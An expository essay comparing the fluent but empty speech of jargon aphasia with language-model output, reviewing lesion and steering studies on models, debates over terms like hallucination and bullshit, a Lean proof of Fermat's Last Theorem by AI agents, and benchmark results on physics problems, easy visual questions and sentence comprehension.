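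Some researchers object to separating fluency from understanding at all. In Construction Grammar, the school of linguistics that Scivetti and colleagues draw on, a language consists of pairings of form and meaning, so knowing the form of "let alone" without its meaning does not count as knowing the construction. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that language and thought can be separate in adults without having developed separately, a point Varley and colleagues make about arithmetic. It adds that language may shape thinking in ways that tests of people with aphasia do not detect.

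Both objections may be right about people, but they matter less when describing what models can do at a given stage, since the models that Scivetti and colleagues followed did learn the form of "let alone" before its meaning. *Large Language Models* (2023), an essay on what it means to say that models understand, also describes the distinction as useful whether or not one accepts the claims about the brain.

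### What later training added

Large models early in training, and some small models even after training, produced fluent text with very little meaning. This partly answers the objection that fluency has to be learned through comprehension, because the models learned much of English grammar before they passed tests of what sentences mean or imply. But their grammar was still imperfect when their text made the least sense, so the evidence does not show that perfect fluency can develop without any comprehension.

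After models became fluent, most of their further gains came from more of the same training. OLMo-2 was trained on about 300 times as much text after it began to write well-formed prose as before, and its scores for knowledge and reasoning kept rising during that training. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* credits the intensive training that developers add after this stage with a marked improvement in reasoning, one of the abilities that Mahowald and colleagues had found uneven.

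Grammar tests detect little of this. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter Pythia model went from near chance to above 90% on subject–verb agreement after training on 4 billion tokens, then stayed stable until 286 billion. Someone who tested only agreement would have rated the early and late versions of the model about the same.

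## Do language models work or break down like people with aphasia?

A model could write text that resembles jargon without working anything like an injured brain. Some researchers have looked for a deeper similarity by comparing activity inside language models with brain scans of people with aphasia. Others have deliberately damaged models to see whether their writing breaks down the way speech does after a stroke.

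### Models and resting brains

In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025) studied undamaged models. The models' fluent but often wrong answers reminded the researchers of receptive aphasia, a loose term for aphasias that mainly affect comprehension. The team wanted to know whether the activity inside the models was similar too.

For the human side, they used existing scans of 234 people with aphasia after a stroke, 15 people who had had a stroke but had no aphasia, and 63 who had never had a stroke. Everyone had lain in the scanner without a task. The researchers then applied a method called energy landscape analysis, which works as follows:

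1. Group regions of the brain into nine networks, and mark each network as active (+1) or inactive (−1) at every moment of the scan. This allows 2⁹, or 512, different patterns.
2. Give each pattern an "energy" *E*, which is low for common patterns and high for rare ones. The probability of a pattern is proportional to e^(−*E*), and *E* = −Σ *h*ᵢσᵢ − ½ Σ *J*ᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ. Here σᵢ is the state of network *i*, *h*ᵢ is its tendency to be active, and *J*ᵢⱼ is the tendency of networks *i* and *j* to be in the same state.
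3. Find every pattern whose energy is lower than that of all the patterns that differ from it in just one network. Each of these is the bottom of a valley.
4. Simulate a walk of 100,000 steps across the landscape. Each step tries a neighbouring pattern at random, and always moves there if it is lower but only sometimes if it is higher. Record how long the walk stays in each valley and how often it crosses from one valley to another.

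The researchers summarised each walk with two Gini coefficients, which economists use to measure income inequality. The first measures inequality in staying time. It is 0 if a walk spends equal time in every valley and approaches 1 as a few valleys take up nearly all the time. The second measures inequality among the crossings.

Crossings were more unequal in people with receptive aphasia than in people who had had a stroke but did not have aphasia. The researchers then sorted the internal units of each of four language models into nine groups by similar activity, and analysed the models in the same way. Both coefficients were higher in the models than in people without aphasia, but not clearly different from those in people with receptive aphasia. Watanabe and colleagues concluded that the models and people with receptive aphasia process information similarly.

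That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Only six of the 52 people in the receptive group had Wernicke's aphasia. The other 46 had conduction aphasia, which usually impairs comprehension mildly if at all. Most of the "receptive" patients therefore did not have the poor comprehension that the comparison is about.

The statistics are also weak. The researchers found no significant difference in staying time between GPT-2 and the six people with Wernicke's aphasia, and took this as a sign of similarity. But with six people, even a fairly large difference can fail to reach significance. The receptive group's staying times also differed only marginally from those of people without aphasia. If "no significant difference" meant "the same", the receptive group would be the same as both the models and the people without aphasia, although those two differ from each other. The models' landscapes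 also had deeper valleys than those of any of the people.

The conditions were also hard to compare. The people were resting, while three of the models were writing long continuations of random 20-token snippets of real text. The fourth, Google's ALBERT, does not write text, so the researchers fed its internal activity back through the same layer 200,000 times. They report analysing steps 10,000 to 60,000 of each series, but that can't be right for GPT-2, because its series had only 1,023 steps. They also didn't test any network trained on something other than language, so the unequal coefficients may have nothing to do with language.

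Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that some of their patient groups were small and that they should test models larger than the ones they used, which had between 18 million and 13 billion parameters. They also point out that false answers from models may come from inaccurate training text, whereas receptive aphasia comes from an injury. The speech of people with Wernicke's aphasia, they add, tends to be less coherent and less complex than what models write, and this difference undercuts the resemblance that prompted the study.

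### Lesions aimed at a type of aphasia

Researchers lesion a model by disabling some of its parts, and ask it the same questions before and after. Plaut and Shallice did this with their small reading network. Because the damage is exact and reversible, researchers can try thousands of different lesions on the same model, which no one could do with patients.

Each layer of a typical language model has two main components. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward component processes each token separately. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to produce Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia by damaging the feed-forward components of two related models. In one of them, OLMoE, each layer's feed-forward component is divided into 64 small "experts", and the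 model uses eight of them for each token. The other, OLMo, has undivided feed-forward components.

The researchers trained one copy of each model on transcripts of people with Broca's aphasia and another on transcripts of people with Wernicke's aphasia. To measure how much each part of the model contributed to this learning, they multiplied the value of every weight (an adjustable number in the network) in that part by how strongly training was pushing it to change, then added up the sizes of the results. They then disabled the highest-scoring parts in the original model, up to 2% of the total.

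The researchers tested the damaged models with a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test scored out of 100. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even slight damage could push them below the cutoff. Scores fell as they disabled more parts, and fell further than when they disabled the same number at random.

This shows that the method finds parts that matter, but the score measures the severity of an aphasia, not its type. To check the type, Wang and colleagues used a program trained to distinguish Broca's speech from Wernicke's. It assigned between 80% and 95% of the texts to the intended type. However, those texts came not from the damaged models but from the copies trained on patients' transcripts, which should be able to imitate patients.

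The evidence that lesions produced different types of aphasia therefore comes mainly from answers to one question, "How are you today?" After the lesion meant to cause Broca's aphasia, OLMoE answered only "Yes". After the one meant to cause Wernicke's aphasia, OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." The first reply is short and the second is off the subject, but a single reply can't establish a pattern of symptoms. It is also unclear why these lesions should produce the intended types. Even if a part of a model helps it learn to imitate Wernicke's aphasia, losing that part wouldn't necessarily cause it.

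### The Text Aphasia Battery

Roll and colleagues tested such claims more strictly by recording the individual symptoms of damaged models. They thought that asking which type of aphasia a model most resembles would hide how it differs from every type.

They used the Text Aphasia Battery for this, which they and other researchers had adapted from a short clinical test to suit systems that only read and write. Its four parts require a model to write a few sentences on a subject such as its first job, pick a word that fits a description ("Which one is an animal with a mane?"), answer yes-or-no questions ("Are babies watched by babysitters?"), and repeat words and sentences exactly. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each answer for 21 symptoms, including invented words, missing grammatical words and unclear meaning. The battery's developers had earlier checked Gemini's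 marks against those of human experts on 561 texts.

Roll and colleagues tested five models with about one billion parameters each. To make each lesion, they set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the numbers in one table of weights in one layer to zero. They used the same list of symptoms to compare 112,426 answers from the damaged models with 6,000 samples from AphasiaBank, a large collection of recorded speech.

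| Symptom | AphasiaBank samples | Answers from damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off the subject | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Getting stuck on the same words | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Empty speech, the symptom closest to the popular idea of Wernicke's aphasia, was about 70 times as common in the human samples as in those from damaged models. The gap would probably be wider if the human samples had not included 1,000 from people without aphasia. Damaged models mostly repeated themselves. After one lesion, a model described a scene by writing "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

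A few answers did resemble jargon. One model, describing a boy and a girl, wrote that each of them "has a thing" and that they were "doing the thing now", which is as vague as much of what K.C. said. Another called a cutting tool a "kneec". But the models' symptoms rarely occurred together as they do in patients. Of the samples that human experts had marked, 50 of the 306 from humans and none of the 255 from models fitted a template for one of the classical types of aphasia.

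The researchers also measured the probability one model assigned to 50 samples of speech from people with aphasia and 50 from people without it. The model gave the aphasic speech a lower probability, by about half a standard deviation. If a lesion had made the model more like a patient, this gap should have narrowed, but it was almost the same size after two different lesions.

Roll and colleagues concluded that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain is organised, and that we shouldn't expect them from every damaged language system. The results fit this conclusion well, but the people and the models did different tasks. The figures for single symptoms are also uncertain, because when a second language model, Qwen, marked 500 of the answers again, its marks agreed with Gemini's hardly more than chance would predict. A third model, Gemma, agreed considerably better.

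The largest problem is that most of the lesions had little effect. When the models wrote connected text, the average rate of problems with meaning was 4.4% before damage and 4.3% after. The average rate of repetition, stock phrases and straying from the subject was 32.3% before and 33.4% after. Much of the repetition probably occurred because the researchers had the models always choose the most probable next token, which tends to trap small models in loops. Many lesions were also mild, or were in later layers where damage had almost no effect. The percentages therefore describe a typical lesion, and an unusual one might still produce text much closer to jargon.

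### Searching for a lesion

In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a team from several American universities looked for such lesions in attention heads, the units within an attention component that pick out different information from earlier tokens. They asked 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters to tell the Cinderella story and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. AphasiaBank has many recordings of people doing the same two tasks.

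The team first trained a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of five classes. Three were kinds of aphasic speech (Broca's, Wernicke's, and a combined class for two milder types), one was speech without aphasia, and the last was "model scrambles", meaning loops, stray brackets and other failures that no person would produce. For each model, task and target, they then searched for a lesion:

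1. Disable each head on its own, and record how probable the classifier thinks it is that the resulting answer belongs to the target class.
2. Starting with the heads that raised this probability most, disable more and more of them together until it exceeds 50%.
3. Switch heads back on one at a time, and leave each one on if the probability stays above 50%. The heads that remain off are the lesion.

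The search succeeded in 17 of 22 combinations of model and task when the target was Wernicke's aphasia. After the team disabled 13 of the 128 heads in one small model, its story of Cinderella included the words "it is to be able that we are not in any way". A larger model wrote "I can'dough" after the team disabled 109 of its 1,600 heads. These samples look more like jargon than anything Wang and colleagues reported.

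The evidence is partly circular, because the classifier that guided the search also decided whether it had succeeded. When tested on patients' transcripts it had not seen in training, the classifier identified only 42 of the 92 from people with Wernicke's aphasia. It also labelled the answer "You have to ask for it!" as Broca's aphasia, although that is a complete, grammatical sentence. However, human experts agreed with 90% of its labels for the damaged models' answers, so the evidence for a resemblance does not rest on the classifier alone.

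But the resemblance almost always disappeared when the team gave the models with Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions the other task and five prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery. Of the 184 answers that the classifier could score, only one was of the type that the lesion was supposed to produce. Wernicke's aphasia affects a person's speech whatever the subject, but these lesions produced one answer that looked like Wernicke's aphasia and otherwise damaged the model in a more general way.

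The general damage was considerable. Across all 54 successful lesions, including those for aphasia of any type, the median score on 15 short questions testing comprehension and repetition fell from 8.5 to 4. The Broca-like lesions left the models with a median of only 2 correct answers, and the Wernicke-like lesions with a median of 4. In people, comprehension is usually better in Broca's aphasia, so one would expect the opposite order. (The comparison is rough, since the two kinds of lesion did not succeed in exactly the same models.)

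The lesions also damaged the models' knowledge. Before damage, the two Llama-2 models correctly answered about 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on world history. After each of their lesions, they did about as well as guessing. By contrast, GF still knew what words meant, and Varley's three patients could still do arithmetic.

The team also tested when the damage took effect. When the heads worked normally while the model read the prompt and were off only while it wrote, 53 of the 54 lesions no longer produced the target type. The trouble therefore began before the first word of the answer. Butterworth, by contrast, thought K.C.'s trouble arose each time he searched for the sounds of a content word. His account would predict jargon even from a speaker who fully understood the question, and GF seems to have been such a speaker.

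Restoring the normal activity of a single head while the model read the prompt could undo a lesion's effect. In the median lesion, this worked for 83% of the heads. The answer then usually became a scramble rather than ordinary English. The Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions also shared many heads, with a median overlap of 54% of the smaller lesion. This suggests that the team had found finely balanced combinations of heads that happened to produce one kind of answer, rather than a part of the model that deals with meaning.

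### Steering an undamaged model

The same team had more success with steering, which disables nothing. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Steering adds the same extra list to all of them, which pushes the model's activity in a chosen direction. The team found the direction for Wernicke's aphasia in this way:

1. Give the model transcripts of people with Wernicke's aphasia as though it had written them itself, and average the numbers at one layer.
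2. Do the same with transcripts of people without aphasia.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, **v**, represents how the model's activity differs between the two kinds of speech.
4. Add a multiple of **v** at that layer while the undamaged model reads a new prompt and writes its answer.

The team tried eight layers and eight strengths for each model, and chose the weakest steering that made the classifier label the answer as Wernicke's aphasia. Steering produced that label in 12 of the 22 combinations of model and task, fewer than lesions did. One steered model's Cinderella story was fluent but irrelevant.

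Unlike the lesions, the direction kept much of its effect on prompts the team had not used to choose it. Two experts read the answers to these new prompts, and at least one recognised Wernicke's aphasia in 44 of the 77 answers steered towards it. This lenient counting rule does not explain the result, because under it only 9 of the 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia counted as Wernicke's.

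The two directions were nevertheless very similar. Their median cosine similarity ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 across models and tasks, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Most of what the team added therefore represented aphasic speech in general, and only a small part distinguished the two types. When they added only the part specific to Wernicke's aphasia, the classifier recognised that type in all 22 combinations.

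This is the best evidence that someone can make a language model write something like semantic jargon on many subjects. But the direction came from patients' own words, so steering may mostly make the model imitate them. An actor can learn to speak as though he had Wernicke's aphasia while still understanding everything around him. The team prompted the models only for stories, descriptions and instructions, and did not test whether the steered models could still follow a question or choose the right word from a list. It has therefore reproduced how people with Wernicke's aphasia speak, but has not shown that the models lose comprehension as those people do.

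### Naming the same pictures wrongly

Picture naming allows a closer comparison because the correct answer is known. A group at the University of South Carolina had already shown that a damaged model could produce each kind of naming error in about the same proportions as individual patients. But a model could match a patient's proportions and still fail on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore checked whether the same pictures led to the same kinds of error in the model and in patients.

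The patients were 88 people with aphasia, who had named 175 pictures in repeated sessions. The model was LLaVA, which can process images as well as text. The researchers damaged one of its 40 layers at a time by multiplying some of the weights by random amounts, and collected about 37 million responses. For each kind of response, they ranked the pictures by how often patients gave that kind of response, ranked them again by how often the model did, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

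| Response | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation between patients and model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "spoon" | 0.44 |
| No answer | | 0.42 |
| Word similar in both meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Invented word that sounds like the right one | "cag" | 0.35 |
| Word similar in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Word similar only in sound (a formal error) | "mat" | 0.11 |
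| Invented word unlike the right one | "tolver" | 0.08 |

The last two correlations were not statistically significant, as Yang and colleagues had predicted from how LLaVA works. To say "mat" for "cat", a person needs some link between words that sound alike. LLaVA has no system for speech sounds and builds words from pieces of spelling, so it has no comparable reason to make that mistake. It can still confuse a cat with a dog for something like the reason a patient does.

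The group's earlier work had already found that damaged models produced too few formal errors, which made the prediction less risky. The results also don't divide neatly between meaning and sound, because the model and the patients agreed on invented words that resemble the right one, which also seem to depend on sound. The researchers had made no firm prediction about these errors, but afterwards suggested that pictures with hard-to-find names lead to them in both patients and models, though through different processes. There was also some agreement on formal errors when the researchers looked at each layer separately, with the correlation rising to 0.27 at the best layer.

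The agreement on other errors may arise simply because some pictures, such as a stethoscope and a microscope, were hard for both the patients and the model. If long or uncommon names are hard for both injured people and damaged models, the rankings will correlate even if the two fail for different reasons. However, when failures to answer are excluded, the patients' most frequent kind of error differed from the model's on every picture.

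For neologistic jargon, the comparison fails on the most important point, how the words are produced. Both explanations of neologisms, Butterworth's device and weakly activated words, involve speech sounds. A damaged model can write invented words such as "kneec" or "can'dough" by joining pieces of spelling, so it isn't an example of how K.C. came to say "bandicks".

### From damaged models to undamaged ones

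Even if someone found a lesion that gave a model all the symptoms of Wernicke's aphasia on every subject, this would not show that the undamaged model had been speaking without comprehension. A stroke can leave almost anyone with aphasia, and no one takes this as evidence that healthy people don't understand what they say. Researchers had to damage or steer a model to get jargon from it, which is, if anything, evidence that the model does not normally work that way. In Yang and colleagues' study, the undamaged model's success on different pictures correlated only weakly with the patients', at 0.13, and the correlation rose above 0.5 only after moderate or heavy damage.

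Lesions can still reveal something about how an undamaged model is organised. Roll and colleagues found that damage to feed-forward components led to somewhat more vague and off-topic text than damage to attention components. Damage to early layers was more likely to affect meaning and grammar. But these were differences of degree, and most came from models with about a billion parameters. The researchers detected no symptoms after damaging a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model.

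The most useful lesion for studying fluency and comprehension would leave a model writing fluently on any subject while its comprehension collapsed. None of the lesions in these studies reliably had this effect. Such a lesion would show that a model, like LR, can lose comprehension and stay fluent, so fluent text does not guarantee comprehension in models either. It would not show that the undamaged model lacked comprehension, since a model can only lose an ability it has. Before the team disabled any heads, the four Qwen models in their study answered 13 or 14 of the 15 short questions correctly.

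## Is what today's models write empty in the way jargon is?

Some of what undamaged language models write is false, but being false is a different fault from making no sense.

### Jargon, fabrication and filler

| Kind of output | Example | What it claims | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | "the knife seems more strenuous than anything else" | Nothing that a listener can recover | There is nothing to look up |
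| Fabricated answer | Every withdrawal from a Roth IRA carries a flat 15% tax | Something definite, but false | Read the tax rules |
| Vague filler | "There are many factors to consider, and the best choice depends on your situation" | Almost nothing | Hardly worth checking, since it is true of nearly any choice |

The jargon is RG's remark about a picture of a foot. The tax rule, about a kind of American retirement account, comes from *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026). The paper describes a method of having people answer questions they don't know the answers to. The filler is an invented example. Models fabricate much as people do. In 2023, a New York lawyer found that most of the court decisions in a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT did not exist.

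One way to judge how much a sentence claims is to ask what it rules out. The tax rule rules out every other rate, including zero, while the filler rules out almost nothing. A listener can't say what would make RG's sentence about the knife true or false.

A false sentence must therefore have content, because it describes the world as being a way it is not. Anyone who calls an answer false has already worked out what it claims, and can correct it, for example by looking up the real tax. Nobody could correct RG's sentence without first guessing what he meant.

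The boundaries aren't sharp. AM's remark that the "tween" was coming conveyed a claim to a listener who knew about the Queen's Jubilee. Some speech in aphasia, such as K.C.'s many uses of "thing", is closer to filler.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit?

People usually call a false answer from a language model a "hallucination". Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, observes that technology companies like the word, and gives the example of advice to put glue in pizza sauce so that the cheese doesn't slide off. The word suggests a speaker who sincerely reports what they see or hear but whose senses have misled them. But a model that answers a typed question about pizza hasn't seen or heard anything.

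Clinicians use "confabulation" for people who confidently fill gaps in their memory with false stories, without meaning to deceive anyone. Of the usual labels, this one comes closest to Butterworth's account of K.C., who invented words to replace those he could not find. Someone who confabulates about tax similarly fills a gap in their knowledge with a rule that sounds like tax law. But a rule such as "a flat 15% tax" is a claim, unlike an invented word such as "bandicks".

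Researchers don't all mean the same thing by "confabulation" in language models. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of whether models can find errors in scientific text, describes it as fluent, plausible content with subtle factual mistakes. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the word for wrong answers that persist whatever the user changes when asking. A subtle mistake that disappears when the user rephrases the question would be a confabulation under the first definition but not the second.

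In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected that "hallucination" and "confabulation" make a false answer sound like a special malfunction, although a model produces true and false answers by the same process of predicting tokens. They preferred "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. What a bullshitter says "need not be false". For example, a student who bluffs through a seminar wants to seem well read, and may be right about some of the book.

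Hicks and his co-authors were confident that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, but they did not insist that it intends to mislead anyone. They argued that if it has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth, and if it does have intentions, its design directs it towards convincing text rather than accuracy.

The point about having no intentions is weaker than it sounds, because a thermometer has no intentions either and its readings are still useful. The point about design depends on how developers train a model, and it is less accurate now than it was for the first ChatGPT. Training now often includes tasks whose results developers can check, and a convincing wrong answer on those tasks gets no reward. However, people's ratings can still reward a reply for sounding right. Andrew J. Routledge's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Times Higher Education, 2025) goes further and argues that the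 label rests on a misunderstanding of both Frankfurt's philosophy and the technology.

Whichever label is best, they all apply to speech that makes claims, so none of them fits a sentence about a strenuous knife. Other people can catch out the bluffing student only because he has said something about the book.

### Why fluent text can't satisfy a proof checker

People can write convincing proofs that are wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a prize for a proof drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, 1908. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. A reviewer's question exposed a serious gap in it only after two months of checking, and Wiles took a year to repair it.

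Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Suppose that a proof depends on the fact that the product of two odd numbers is odd. In an article, a mathematician might just write "clearly, the product is odd". A proof in Lean has to include the reason:

1. The two odd numbers are 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, for some whole numbers *a* and *b*.
2. Their product is 4*ab* + 2*a* + 2*b* + 1.
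3. This equals 2(2*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1, which is twice a whole number plus one, and so is odd.

If the last step had 2(*ab* + *a* + *b*) + 1 instead, it would look just as good to someone skimming the page. But the two expressions would no longer be equal, and Lean would reject the proof. Lean checks only whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what the proof has already established, so a confident tone or a natural style doesn't affect the result.

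In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. (An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a file editor, and act on the results.) The work took 11 days and came to 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. If nobody had checked those theorems, and each had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would have been 0.999²⁹⁵⁰⁰, or about one in seven trillion.

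A checked file can still mislead. A writer can put the word "sorry" in place of a proof and fill it in later, but the finished proof contains no such placeholders, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. A writer can also add extra assumptions, but this proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Finally, the theorem proved might not be quite the same as Fermat's, so another program compared it with the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean.

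*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. Their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. They had no internet access and no researcher directing them, but they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof, so the second proof is not independent of the first.

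In both runs the agents could use Lean to find their mistakes and try again, so the finished proofs don't show how often a model's first attempt was right.

### Physics answers that nobody could guess

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems, written mostly in English, from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert in the right field could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The researchers adapted the problems so that each answer was a number, or a series of numbers, that would be hard to guess. They graded only those numbers, so a well-written explanation with the wrong answer earned no credit.

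OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web and write its own programs, for an average of less than three dollars each. Without web search, it solved 46. It was the best of five agents. The weakest solved 21 with web search and 26 without.

One problem involved adapting a published black hole calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Those formulas are real physics, and a reader who didn't know the field would have had trouble telling that they were wrong for this problem.

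The researchers at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found that the model had been right and the specialists' solutions were wrong. The model could not have reached those answers by copying what the examiners expected.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so the scores would vary somewhat on another run. They also couldn't rule out that answers had leaked, because some specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions. They graded only the final number, which left the reasoning unchecked. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of physics research, warns that a matching number doesn't establish that the reasoning behind it is valid. A model could reach a correct number through two mistakes that cancel out, but this is unlikely to have happened for 49 answers out of 50.

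### Mistakes on easy questions

Models that can do research-level physics still miss questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in 136 families of four closely related questions. One example is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The researchers tested 18 models and asked each one every question six times. They wanted to know how likely a model was to answer a whole family correctly on four tries per question, or 16 tries in all. If a model is right on *c* of its six tries at one question, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all right is

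C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *c*. A model that is right five times out of six gets 5/15, or one in three. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
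| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These are the five best models, and their average in the last column is 85.8%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have answered only about 70% of them correctly on all 16 tries (0.978¹⁶). It did better because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

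People who answered one question from each family were right 90.8% of the time, so the best models' accuracy isn't low by human standards. But different kinds of questions are hard for people and for models. On a larger set of candidate questions, people scored lowest on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and highest on visual questions (84%), while the models averaged 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on visual questions.

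Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The models often misjudged an object's position or direction, or miscounted objects. In 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. These answers are false, but they make definite claims about the picture, and many are nearly right, unlike the jargon "The knife seems more strenuous" said about a foot.

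In another 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the usual solution to a well-known puzzle even though the question differed in a crucial detail, or it accepted a false premise. Many people similarly answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on ...", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

The percentages for types of error are approximate, because the language model that sorted the errors was one of the 18 tested. The overall scores also don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

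The results show that a model's success on hard problems is a poor guide to its success on easy problems of another kind. But a model's mistake in counting a row of mugs doesn't invalidate a proof it has written.

### Who supplies the content?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the content comes from the model, because readers may be supplying it. This happens with jargon, as when Butterworth and his helpers guessed at what K.C. had meant. A chatbot user may do the same on a smaller scale by reading a sensible point into vague filler.

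But a generous reader can't make a bad proof pass in Lean, because the checker applies the same rules however anyone interprets the proof. Nor can a reader make a wrong number right. People did decide what Lean's symbols and the physicists' terms stand for, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can grasp such meanings, but whether a particular proof is valid is a separate question.

A sceptic who says the content comes from the people who wrote the training text is harder to answer. Claude's proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument that other mathematicians had published, so the main ideas were human. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports the view of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to write such a proof in Lean. He says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what this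 kind of formal proof-writing can now do. Nobody had written a complete proof in Lean before, and the agents had to supply the many steps that Lean requires and published proofs leave out.

The physics results also support the sceptic in part. Most agents did about as well without web search, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models have memorised much of the research literature. But as far as the researchers know, the answers were not public, and a memorised formula for five dimensions gives the wrong result in four. Kelly and colleagues found familiar-puzzle errors, which we would expect from a model that repeats its training text where it doesn't apply, but these were a small share of the wrong answers.

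Solutions to open problems are stronger evidence against this objection than a new version of a known proof. Chandra and colleagues cite several problems that AI agents have solved, including the million-dollar prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The training text provided definitions and methods, but it could not have contained a solution that none of its writers had.

A language model's text would not be empty even if all its content came from people. A photocopied train timetable contains only what its authors put in it, and passengers can still use it to catch a train. But the photocopier doesn't understand the timetable, so content in a text isn't enough to show that whatever produced the text understands it.

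## Do language models understand what they can write, and notice when it is wrong?

Researchers have tested whether language models understand text and notice mistakes, as clinicians test people with jargon aphasia. The results have changed a great deal since 2023.

### Who kissed Molly?

For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2024), Dentella, Günther and colleagues wrote 40 short texts, each followed by a yes-or-no question. In one, John deceives Mary and Mary deceives Lucy, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. They asked seven models every question six times, three with no limit on the length of the reply and three with an instruction to answer in one word. They also tested 400 people, who each answered half of the questions three times.

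As a group, the models did no better than guessing. ChatGPT-4 did best, with 83% right, while Llama 2 and Falcon got 66% and Google's Bard did worse than chance. When asked each question three times, Bard gave the same answer every time on only 66% of the questions, and Falcon, the most consistent model, did so on 83%. People got about 90% right and rarely changed their answers.

In one of the stranger mistakes, Google's Gemini was told that John "read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and replied at length that nobody could say whether John had read to Franck without more information, such as what he was reading. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models did not really understand language, and that such flaws are inherent in language modelling.

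Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues replied in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) that the questions were puzzles rather than simple sentences. Two-fifths of them asked about actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. In one text, Steve hugs Molly and Molly kisses Donna, and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The official answer is no, but a reader might reasonably suppose that Donna kissed her back. People made more mistakes on these questions too.

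Goldberg and colleagues gave the same questions to 120 new people. Those who could look back at the text got 85% right, and those who could not got 73%, which was below GPT-4's 81%. The first group may be the fairer comparison, because a language model has the whole text available while it writes its answer. The choice matters only for the older models, because a newer OpenAI model from the o1 series, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, got every question right. The flaw disappeared quickly, which suggests that it is not inherent in language modelling, but by then the questions and answers were public and could have entered the training text.

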